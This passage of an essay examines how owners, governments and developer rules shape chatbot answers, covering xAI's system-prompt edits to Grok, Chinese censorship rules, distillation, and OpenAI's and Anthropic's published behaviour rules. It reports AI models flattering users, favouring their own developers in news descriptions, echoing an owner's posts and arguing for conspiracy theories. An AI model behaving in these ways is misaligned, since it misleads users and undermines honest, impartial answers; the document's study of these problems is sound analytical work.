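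However, similar essays do not show that students think alike, since a student may accept ChatGPT's wording without adopting its views. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describe the essay experiment as small and short, and caution that nobody has established whether its effects last. No long-term study discussed here tracks the beliefs of a whole population.

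The mathematical models therefore give conditions under which knowledge would narrow, but they do not show that it is narrowing. To find out, researchers would need to measure several things the models assume. For Peterson's model, these are how often people look beyond an AI answer and whether they do so more when the answers leave out something useful. For Le's, it is how much new writing contains information its author found independently. Counting human-written pages would not be enough, because their authors may have taken the substance from a chatbot.

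For the economic model, Kallel and El Louadi call for estimates of how much people reduce their effort as AI improves, how quickly general knowledge goes out of date, and how much each person's effort adds to what everyone knows. They expect the last to be the hardest to estimate. Their version of elasticity measures the response to AI's accuracy, but the threshold of 4 refers to the response to the reward for learning, so an estimate of their elasticity could not be compared directly with that threshold.

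They also warn that falling activity on a public site does not prove that people have stopped solving problems. Programmers who left Stack Overflow may discuss the same questions in private chats or on company websites. Shared knowledge could even grow if people spend the time they save on other public work.

Qiu and colleagues suggest testing the effects with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. Researchers have used an extension to hide Google's AI Overviews, but only for two weeks. A year-long trial could show whether people who rely on AI come to know fewer uncommon things, or agree with each other more.

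Even that trial would miss part of the loop, because the people without AI would be reading a web that others had written with its help. Comparing whole communities would capture more of the loop. When a company launches an answer engine in one language a year or more before another, as Google did with Overviews, researchers could compare how the range of claims in new articles changes in each language.

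## Owners, governments and open-weight rivals: Grok and the Chinese models

In the models of knowledge collapse, nobody intends to narrow what people know. But the owner of an answer engine can change its answers on purpose, and a government can require particular answers by law. How easily they can do this matters for two of the tests of a monopoly of knowledge: control by few and room for rivals.

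The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also owns the social network X, where people can tag Grok in a public conversation and get a public reply. *Asking Grok* (2026) examines 169,137 of these exchanges. The median response time was 2.68 minutes, and over half the requests were in languages other than English. People often used Grok to check whether claims were true.

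Developers give a chatbot written instructions, called a system prompt, which it receives before the user's question and which take priority over it. Changing these instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly because the company doesn't have to retrain the model (Fortune, 2025).

### How xAI changed Grok's answers

In February 2025, X users discovered that someone had altered Grok so it would not name Musk when asked who spread misinformation, according to PolitiFact. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone. On 14 May another edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI again called the change unauthorized. The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online.

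The changes that summer were official, and some followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. xAI then revised the prompt repeatedly. The dates below come from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and from *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), which reproduces the edits.

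| July 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| By 6 July | Added: assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well supported |
| 9 July | Removed: the line about politically incorrect claims |
| 11 July | Added: do not blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
| 12 July | Added: a similar line allowing politically incorrect replies |
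| 15 July | Added: answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

The removal on 9 July came after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, at first suspected that the published lines about biased media and political incorrectness had caused this. xAI later blamed other lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI had never included those lines in the prompts it published on GitHub, so anyone who relied on them to see how the company was steering Grok saw only part of its instructions.

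The edit of 15 July dealt with a different problem. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The news agency AFP found that it did this only for certain questions, as SpaceDaily reports. xAI said that because the model had no opinion of its own and could identify xAI as its developer, it looked for what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, an owner can influence a model's answers without giving it any instructions. xAI said it did not want the model to behave this way and promised to fix the model itself, according to The Decoder (2025).

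Musk also objected to Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization, and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WUSF (2025).

### What tests of Grok can establish

Single answers like these could be flukes, since a chatbot may reply differently each time. To see how much the instructions mattered, The New York Times put the same 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. By 11 July the edits had moved more than half the answers right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as FlowingData notes. A version for businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

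Musk could therefore change many answers within days, though he could not control the direction of every change. Changing answers through training is slower but may have deeper effects. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that Musk invited X users to submit "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true.

Changes made in training are harder for outsiders to trace. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, using simulated users who differed only in the political views they revealed in small talk. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3's answers in July 2026 with Grok 3's from an earlier set of conversations in February. On a scale where 0 is the most opposed to abortion, Grok 3 agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately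 conservative ones. Grok 4.3 gave strongly liberal users middling answers, between 3.9 and 4.7, but still averaged 0.8 with strongly conservative users.

Counting each refusal as a neutral 5 gives averages of 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3, which hides most of the change. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change. Nobody can repeat the test on Grok 3, because xAI has withdrawn the model.

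Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, recorded a change in Grok's ratings by accident. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement that stretched accepted ideas in evolutionary biology into a case against migration. In late October 2025, the scores from Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100 and averaged 33. About two weeks later, they averaged 71 and hardly varied. xAI had announced no change, though Musk had reposted a claim about a new system prompt.

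The same model's score had stayed at about 25 through the API, the connection that programmers use. Scarso and colleagues call the change on the website a silent patch. But xAI may have started sending the website's questions to a cheaper model, Grok 4 Fast, rather than changing the prompt. Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 every time through the API. By February 2026 the website was returning zero in 13 of 15 attempts, with no public explanation for that change either.

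Other companies make unannounced changes too. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the same statement in all 15 attempts on Anthropic's website, but later versions of Claude gave it a score. Grok differs in that its owner publicly complains about particular political answers and then promises to change them. Many of Grok's replies are also public, so X users found the early edits within days. Similar edits to a chatbot that people use in private would have been much harder to notice.

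### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", presented it as a more neutral alternative. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that the first version drew heavily on Wikipedia. Its articles were longer than Wikipedia's and had more citations, but xAI had dropped most of Wikipedia's restrictions on sources, and the articles cited questionable sites more often.

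*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. Four language models, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 30%. All four found more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in the ratings by Grok, which wrote Grokipedia's articles.

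Vlahos and colleagues then compared the ratings with experts' scores for the ideology of each politician's party. On Grokipedia, ratings were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation a politician's party was further to the economic right. Politicians from parties that support LGBT equality did slightly worse there and slightly better on Wikipedia. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

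Vlahos and colleagues gave these models a definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they left it out for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. They also did not check the ratings against human readers, which is a more serious weakness. Claude called only 25% of the articles neutral while DeepSeek called 87% neutral, so the ratings are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

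Few people visit Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia, but its articles reach people through other companies' products. Vlahos and colleagues cite tests by The Guardian in January 2026 in which ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini relied on it more than ordinary Google search did for questions about American politicians. Someone who has never used Grok may therefore get a Grok-written account of a senator from a competitor's product. Volunteers can correct Wikipedia directly, but xAI controls the system that writes Grokipedia.

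### Chinese rules on content

The Chinese government restricts what all chatbots offered to the public can say. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or damages national unity.

A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical tests for these principles. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and show that it refused at least 95% of them. They also needed 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that avoided politics altogether would therefore have failed. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

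In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

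The Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, which models learn from a much wider range of sources. This suggests that censored Chinese-language training text is not the whole explanation. Deliberate post-training is a likely cause. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, though the agency has an obvious interest in the comparison.

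Refusals by non-Chinese chatbots can also depend on the language of the question. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. DeepSeek's restrictions apply only to certain subjects. In Timoneda's own tests, it supported the scientific consensus on climate change whatever the user's politics, and did so more consistently than Grok. A European who asks DeepSeek about climate change may get a good answer and have no reason to suspect that its answers about Tibet are different.

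### Whether users can remove the restrictions

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and change. The downloaded model does not include some restrictions, such as the filter in DeepSeek's own app that can delete an answer after the model has started writing it. Restrictions from post-training, however, are stored in the model's parameters, so they remain in each copy until someone retrains it.

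Perplexity did so in February 2025. Its staff identified about 300 subjects censored in China, collected 40,000 user prompts about them, retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer, and released the result as R1 1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller version answered freely at full precision, but that some of the refusals came back when the researchers compressed its parameters, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware.

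Users can therefore remove much of the censorship, but they need skill, computing power and a good list of censored topics. Most people will use a copy that a company has already modified, so that company decides how the model answers. Users of R1 1776, for example, get Perplexity's choices instead of the Chinese government's.

### American purchasing rules

The United States has no comparable law for chatbots offered to the public, but the federal government has set conditions for those it buys. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires language models sold to federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March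 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

A company can refuse these terms and still sell to everyone else, which a company in China cannot do. But a large customer can influence the product other people use, because maintaining two versions costs money. The order is also partisan. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour, and the officials who judge neutrality work for a president with strong views on the subject.

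The rules did not keep Grok out of government. In September 2025, two months after the "MechaHitler" replies, the federal purchasing agency agreed to offer it to other agencies for 42 cents each. Vice President JD Vance warned that the people building AI would push their politics into its answers, but Molloy (2026) argues in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that he made an exception for Musk, the one owner who had been caught doing it.

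Two American models favoured opposite parties in a test before the 2026 midterm elections. On 21 October, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and told them not to avoid the question. When GPT chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

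These percentages leave out refusals, which yam News (2026) counts as 313 for GPT and 375 for Grok. With refusals included, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of its 1,437 replies, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its 1,437. Grok's choices also depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races.

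Convovo queried the models through the API. Both companies' consumer apps, which add their own instructions, refused the same question. xAI's prompt for Grok 4, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Most voters would therefore not have seen these recommendations in ChatGPT or Grok, though they might see them in another company's product built on the same models.

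### Chinese developers as Innis's margin

Chinese developers partly fit Innis's description of the margin. American companies cannot shut them down, and US export restrictions on advanced chips gave them a reason to build models that need less computing power. They publish the kind of model that customers of the leading American companies can otherwise only rent.

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. People who want an open-weight model without Chinese content rules therefore get one about three months behind Kimi.

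Benchmarks may be a poor guide to how reliable a model is as a source of everyday information. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested models on practical questions from American voters. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave accurate and complete answers 63% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5, and it relied on outdated information more than any other model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 scored only slightly higher, at 64% and 66%, so low scores were not limited to Chinese models.

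Being able to download a model is of little use to someone who can't run it. Willison estimates that Grok-1, which xAI released as an open-weight model in 2024, needs about 320 GB of graphics memory, more than ten times what a good home computer has. DeepSeek's R1 has more than twice as many parameters. Most users therefore pay a company to run the model for them. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 to process a million tokens of input, compared with $3 for Grok 4. But xAI offered Grok 4 Fast for $0.20, so a closed model can be just as cheap. The lasting advantage of an open-weight model is that many companies can run it, so customers can switch companies and keep using the same model.

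Use of Chinese models is substantial but uneven. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models processed about 13% of all tokens in an average week in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Developers who use OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but very little in North America and most of Europe. Timoneda estimates that OpenAI's and Google's systems each have over 900 million monthly users.

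The Chinese companies therefore provide room for rivals, especially among developers and in countries that American companies do not serve. But they have to follow the rules of the place they work in, as did the foreign printers who supplied France with banned books. In Belarus or Russia, where DeepSeek is a leading chatbot, it may make information easier to get while leaving out some subjects.

### Distillation and borrowed answers

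New companies can catch up quickly through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had collected about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, and used them to train smaller models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

The smaller models learned censorship as well as reasoning. Rager and colleagues compared Llama 3.3, an American model, with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek's version had acquired refusals and set phrases that matched the Chinese government's positions, even though the training examples were meant mainly to make it better at mathematics and programming.

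American companies accuse Chinese developers of using the same method on American models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to write the evasive answers that Chinese rules require.

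A rival made by distillation can end a company's control over prices and access while still giving many of the same answers as the company's model. Distillation may partly explain the similarity researchers have measured across models, though shared web text could also explain much of it. The original model's developer doesn't control the copies, so if it corrects a mistake in its own model, the copies keep the mistake until their developers retrain them.

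The number of brands can be misleading because different brands may use the same model. A person who switches from Claude to Grok Bot for a second opinion may get another answer from Claude. In October 2026 Musk announced that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). He said it would use whatever was likely to give the best outcome. Anthropic in turn agreed to rent the full capacity of xAI's Colossus data centre, according to Willison.

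More suppliers therefore do not always mean more varied answers. China has many competing developers, but all of them must refuse the same kinds of question. GPT and Grok gave opposite voting advice in Convovo's test, but each model almost always recommended one particular party when it made a choice, so a person who asked only one of them would have heard only one side. A single supplier can also offer varied answers, as xAI did when it sold two versions of Grok that answered The New York Times' political questions differently.

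## Whom a model defers to: the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

xAI changed Grok's political answers by rewriting a short list of instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic use such instructions too, but each has also published a much longer document about how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own Claude's constitution.

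Both documents cover what a model should do when people disagree about the answer. Much of this guidance concerns deference, or how much weight the model should give someone else's judgment.

### Four kinds of deference

Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that vaccines cause autism and asks whether her son should skip his next injection. Four kinds of deference could affect what happens:

- Model to user. The model may respect her right to decide, or it may go further and agree that vaccines cause autism. Researchers call this kind of flattering agreement sycophancy.
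- Model to expert consensus. The model may reply that large studies have found no link.
- Model to developer. The model follows its developer's rules on medical advice. It might also protect the developer, for example if she asks whether anyone has sued the company over bad advice.
- User to model. The mother may accept the answer without checking it.

A change in one of these can affect the others. If developers train a model to agree less with its users, it has to rely on something else, usually experts. If its answers then become more accurate, users have more reason to stop checking them.

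### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Neither users nor developers who build products on its models can override rules at the two highest levels, root and system. The developer and user levels come next. Users can override a user-level rule by asking explicitly, while a hint is enough to override a guideline, the lowest level. For example, a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

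OpenAI's rules on persuasion have changed since the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the original defaults. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat after the model says it is round. The ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs.

In February 2025 OpenAI dropped that default and introduced a section called "Seek the truth together", described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. By October, the *Model Spec* (2025) included an example in which a user says that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, and it counted a reply much like the flat-Earth one as a violation. It also forbade the model to steer users toward "an agenda of its own", including by leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial subject.

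Under the 2025 rules, the model should answer factual questions from the strongest scientific evidence. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should clearly call slavery and genocide wrong. When views differ, it should give each one attention according to how widely accepted and well supported by evidence it is. The rules leave open whose acceptance counts, which matters because a view of marriage may be common in Nigeria and rare in Sweden.

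On 29 October 2026 OpenAI regrouped the rules in its Model Spec under five values. Its models should stay faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, act with care, and support people's ability to make their own choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two latest versions and thought them similar in philosophy and practice. Objectivity is still the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear.

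The new version includes more on human agency. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

Another new rule covers people who have said they want to learn a skill. If a student of French asks for a translation, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose whether to hand over the work or do it with the model. It should not give her an unwanted lecture, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

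### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023, was a list of short principles that a model used to compare possible replies during training. Some came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. Under one principle, the model chose the reply least likely to offend a non-Western audience.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, explains at length the values and judgment Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic gives it a more central role in training than it gave the old list, and Claude uses it to write some of the training examples.

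Anthropic wants Claude to handle divisive political questions the way a professional who serves the public would. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer its own opinions, a norm that Anthropic calls "professional reticence". If asked, it should make the strongest case for a view it does not hold. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome.

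Anthropic's reasons are partly about scale. Claude talks to so many people that pushing its opinions even slightly could affect a whole society, whereas a person who does this to friends influences only a few people. All copies of a model also have the same parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, and hopes it can help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights". Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn programming.

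The two companies want their models to answer contested questions in similar ways, but they use different methods. OpenAI specifies who may override each rule, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on Claude's character. Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has, if anything, widened. OpenAI's method makes it easier for outsiders to tell when a model has broken a rule, but Anthropic's may work better in situations that no rule covers.

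### "Do you believe in affirmative action?"

OpenAI used this question as an example in the October 2025 version of its rules and accepted two replies. One gave no opinion but offered to present several perspectives. The other called the topic complex and gave an argument from each side: supporters want to make up for historical inequalities, and critics regard any preference based on group identity as discrimination.

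Anthropic's constitution leads to much the same reply, except that Claude can say it has a view but decline to share it. This is probably more useful to someone judging whether the answer is slanted, because training gives any model some tendency to favour one side, whether or not we call it an opinion.

After California voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996, the share of Black and Hispanic students admitted to Berkeley and UCLA fell sharply. Both companies' rules require a model to report this fact plainly. Whether the ban was fair depends on values, so on that question the model should set out the arguments and let the user decide.

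Suppose the user adds, "I'm a conservative, so I assume you agree that it's racist." Under OpenAI's 2026 rules, the model should not treat this as a request for a conservative answer. If the user instead asks for the best conservative argument, both companies want their models to write it.

A developer can change the answer, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to reply as an opponent of affirmative action, and the correct answer to the same question begins with "No". OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where other companies' customizations must not introduce biases that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. Someone could therefore get a balanced answer in ChatGPT and a one-sided answer from the same model in another company's app. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude adjust its default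 balance.

### Whether models follow the rules

According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published rules. A program wrote prompts to test each statement, and the developers' own models judged the replies. *SpecEval* found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even though these judges might be expected to be lenient.

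In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had put the same effort into both answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

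Anthropic designed the test and supplied the judge, although its own model did not come first. A high score doesn't mean that a model is neutral when nobody asks it to take a side. Grok 4 scored well on the test a few months after xAI's edits moved many of its answers to the right.

OpenAI had published its own test of political bias a month earlier, with about 500 questions that ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. The company reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Answers to emotionally charged questions were less neutral when the question took a liberal viewpoint than when it took a conservative one. OpenAI defined bias, wrote the questions and built the automated grader, so the result mainly shows progress by the company's own standard.

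In a 2025 study, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. However, an accurate answer can seem slanted if the evidence favours one party's position, so developers who train only for the appearance of balance may make their models less accurate.

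Flattery has been harder to control. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. *SpecEval* points out that the Model Spec already prohibited flattery. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra signal in training, and people often prefer replies that agree with them.

A model that gives in to a user can also end up with a better answer. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues challenged three older models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of all cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44% and to a wrong one in about 15%. A rule never to give in would have prevented the wrong changes, but also the more numerous corrections.

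In a 2026 Science paper on personal advice, Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* reports that in experiments, people who received flattering replies about a conflict trusted those replies more, became surer that they were right and were less likely to apologize. A model that defers to its users can therefore lead them to defer more to it. The participants also said they were more likely to return to the flattering AI, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery.

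Models may also favour their developers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models on about 200 negative news stories about AI companies, drawn from The New York Times, the technology forum Hacker News and experts' suggestions. It compared how models described their own developer's controversies with how other companies' models described them. According to *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a review written by ChatGPT, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own developers, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no detectable effect. The review also reports that Michael Conklin found no systematic self-interest in a smaller test of four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

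Under Anthropic's written rules, Claude should not favour the company's interests when it advises people. But the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who criticize the company or users who compare Claude with competitors. The news-story test suggests that a written rule is not enough to settle that question.

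### The case for one good answer

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media dispersed influence and that language models return it to expert knowledge. On social media, someone with no training can reach millions, and a post can spread because it is funny or infuriating. AI companies have stronger reasons to care about accuracy, because lawyers, doctors and programmers pay for answers they can use. If Williams is right, a new medium is strengthening a learned class, as Innis thought paper did in China.

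Models from rival companies agree on many facts. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Zuckerman, 2025) describes a study of Grok in which five models judged pairs of contradictory statements, such as whether the Earth is 6,000 or billions of years old. All five, including Grok, gave nearly the same answers, which generally matched scientific opinion.

Experiments suggest that such answers can change people's minds. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them that the theory was false. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99% of them true and none false.

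Ordinary search is a better comparison for answer engines. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned British participants to learn about political issues from a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount.

In another experiment, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average people became no better at telling true headlines from false. They doubted true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false, and they believed false ones more when its fact-check was uncertain.

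Chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) asked GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. It was much less able to promote the theories when instructed to use only accurate information. The instructions a model receives therefore heavily affect whether people end up with more accurate beliefs, and the developer and the businesses that build on its models write most of those instructions.

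### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question using a different source that is right 90% of the time. If the sources make mistakes independently, about ten people will be wrong, but the majority will almost certainly be right. This illustrates a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet.

If all 101 people use one model that is right 90% of the time, each person is as likely to be right as before, but there is now a 10% chance that everyone is wrong. The table shows what happens when only some of them share the model and the others keep their own sources.

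| People who use the shared model | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in a trillion trillion |
| 30 | about 1 in 3 million |
| 40 | 0.4% |
| 51 or more | 10% |

The risk stays small until nearly half the group relies on the shared model. Past that point, the people with other sources can no longer outvote the model's users, although they may still notice the mistake and persuade the others.

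These numbers apply when the alternative is 101 independent sources of the same quality. If each person's own source were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, but about 40 people would be wrong on a typical question. A shared model that is right 99% of the time would make the majority right slightly more often and each person right far more often. This is the strongest argument for a common answer when people act alone, such as when deciding whether to take a medicine.

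The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because people already shared textbooks, wire reports and Wikipedia before AI. One model's mistakes are not perfectly correlated either, since Google's AI Overviews changed their answers to some yes-or-no questions within minutes. The added risk from AI is therefore smaller than the difference between the first and last rows of the table, but it grows as people rely more on a few models.

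### Zuckerman on cultural hegemony

The calculation treats every mistake as random, but some of a model's mistakes depend on who wrote its training text. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman makes this argument using the ideas of Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926. Gramsci asked why workers' protests had led to revolution in Russia but to fascism in Italy. He thought schools, newspapers and churches made the existing order seem like common sense, an influence he called cultural hegemony. In his view, people who wanted a different society would have to change its culture over many years.

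Zuckerman thinks language models automate this hegemony. They learn from people who put a lot of text online, who are disproportionately Western, educated and rich. Filters meant to remove offensive text disproportionately remove African American English and posts by gay and transgender people. In C4, a large collection of web text used for training, Wikipedia is the second-largest source and The New York Times the fourth. Zuckerman's blog ranks 42,458th out of many millions, which is higher than he is comfortable with.

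Models also tend to fill gaps in their knowledge without indicating them. A Kashmiri colleague of Zuckerman's uses ChatGPT to generate writing prompts. It did well with stories about young men in London or Paris, but for Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplied details that could have come from any poor country, and an American reader might not notice. Such mistakes can also affect later models, because companies use language models to moderate posts. If a model wrongly removes posts in Burmese, there is less Burmese writing to train the next one.

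Zuckerman argues that these values are very hard to change, even for an owner as determined as Musk, who resorted to rewriting Grok's instructions. Later evidence suggests they are easier to change than that. Grok 4.3 answered strongly liberal users' questions about abortion quite differently from Grok 3, and Chinese developers have trained lasting restrictions into their models. But changing a model's values doesn't necessarily make it more representative.

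Williams and Zuckerman could both be right that the models spread the views of educated people who write a lot. They disagree about whether that is good, and the answer depends on what the model is asked. People in Srinagar lose nothing by getting the common answer about the age of the Earth, which is the same everywhere. But they know more about life in their city than the people who wrote most of the training text, and a model that defers to the most common account will leave out what they know.

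### Who writes the rules

One company writes the rules for hundreds of millions of people, even when a rule protects independent thinking. OpenAI is aware of this problem. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI makes its models follow instructions rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI has already made some of these judgments by treating euthanasia as an open question and slavery as a settled one. Few people would object to those two. Questions that one country considers settled and another does not are harder, and someone at OpenAI or Anthropic has to decide whether a model treats them as open.

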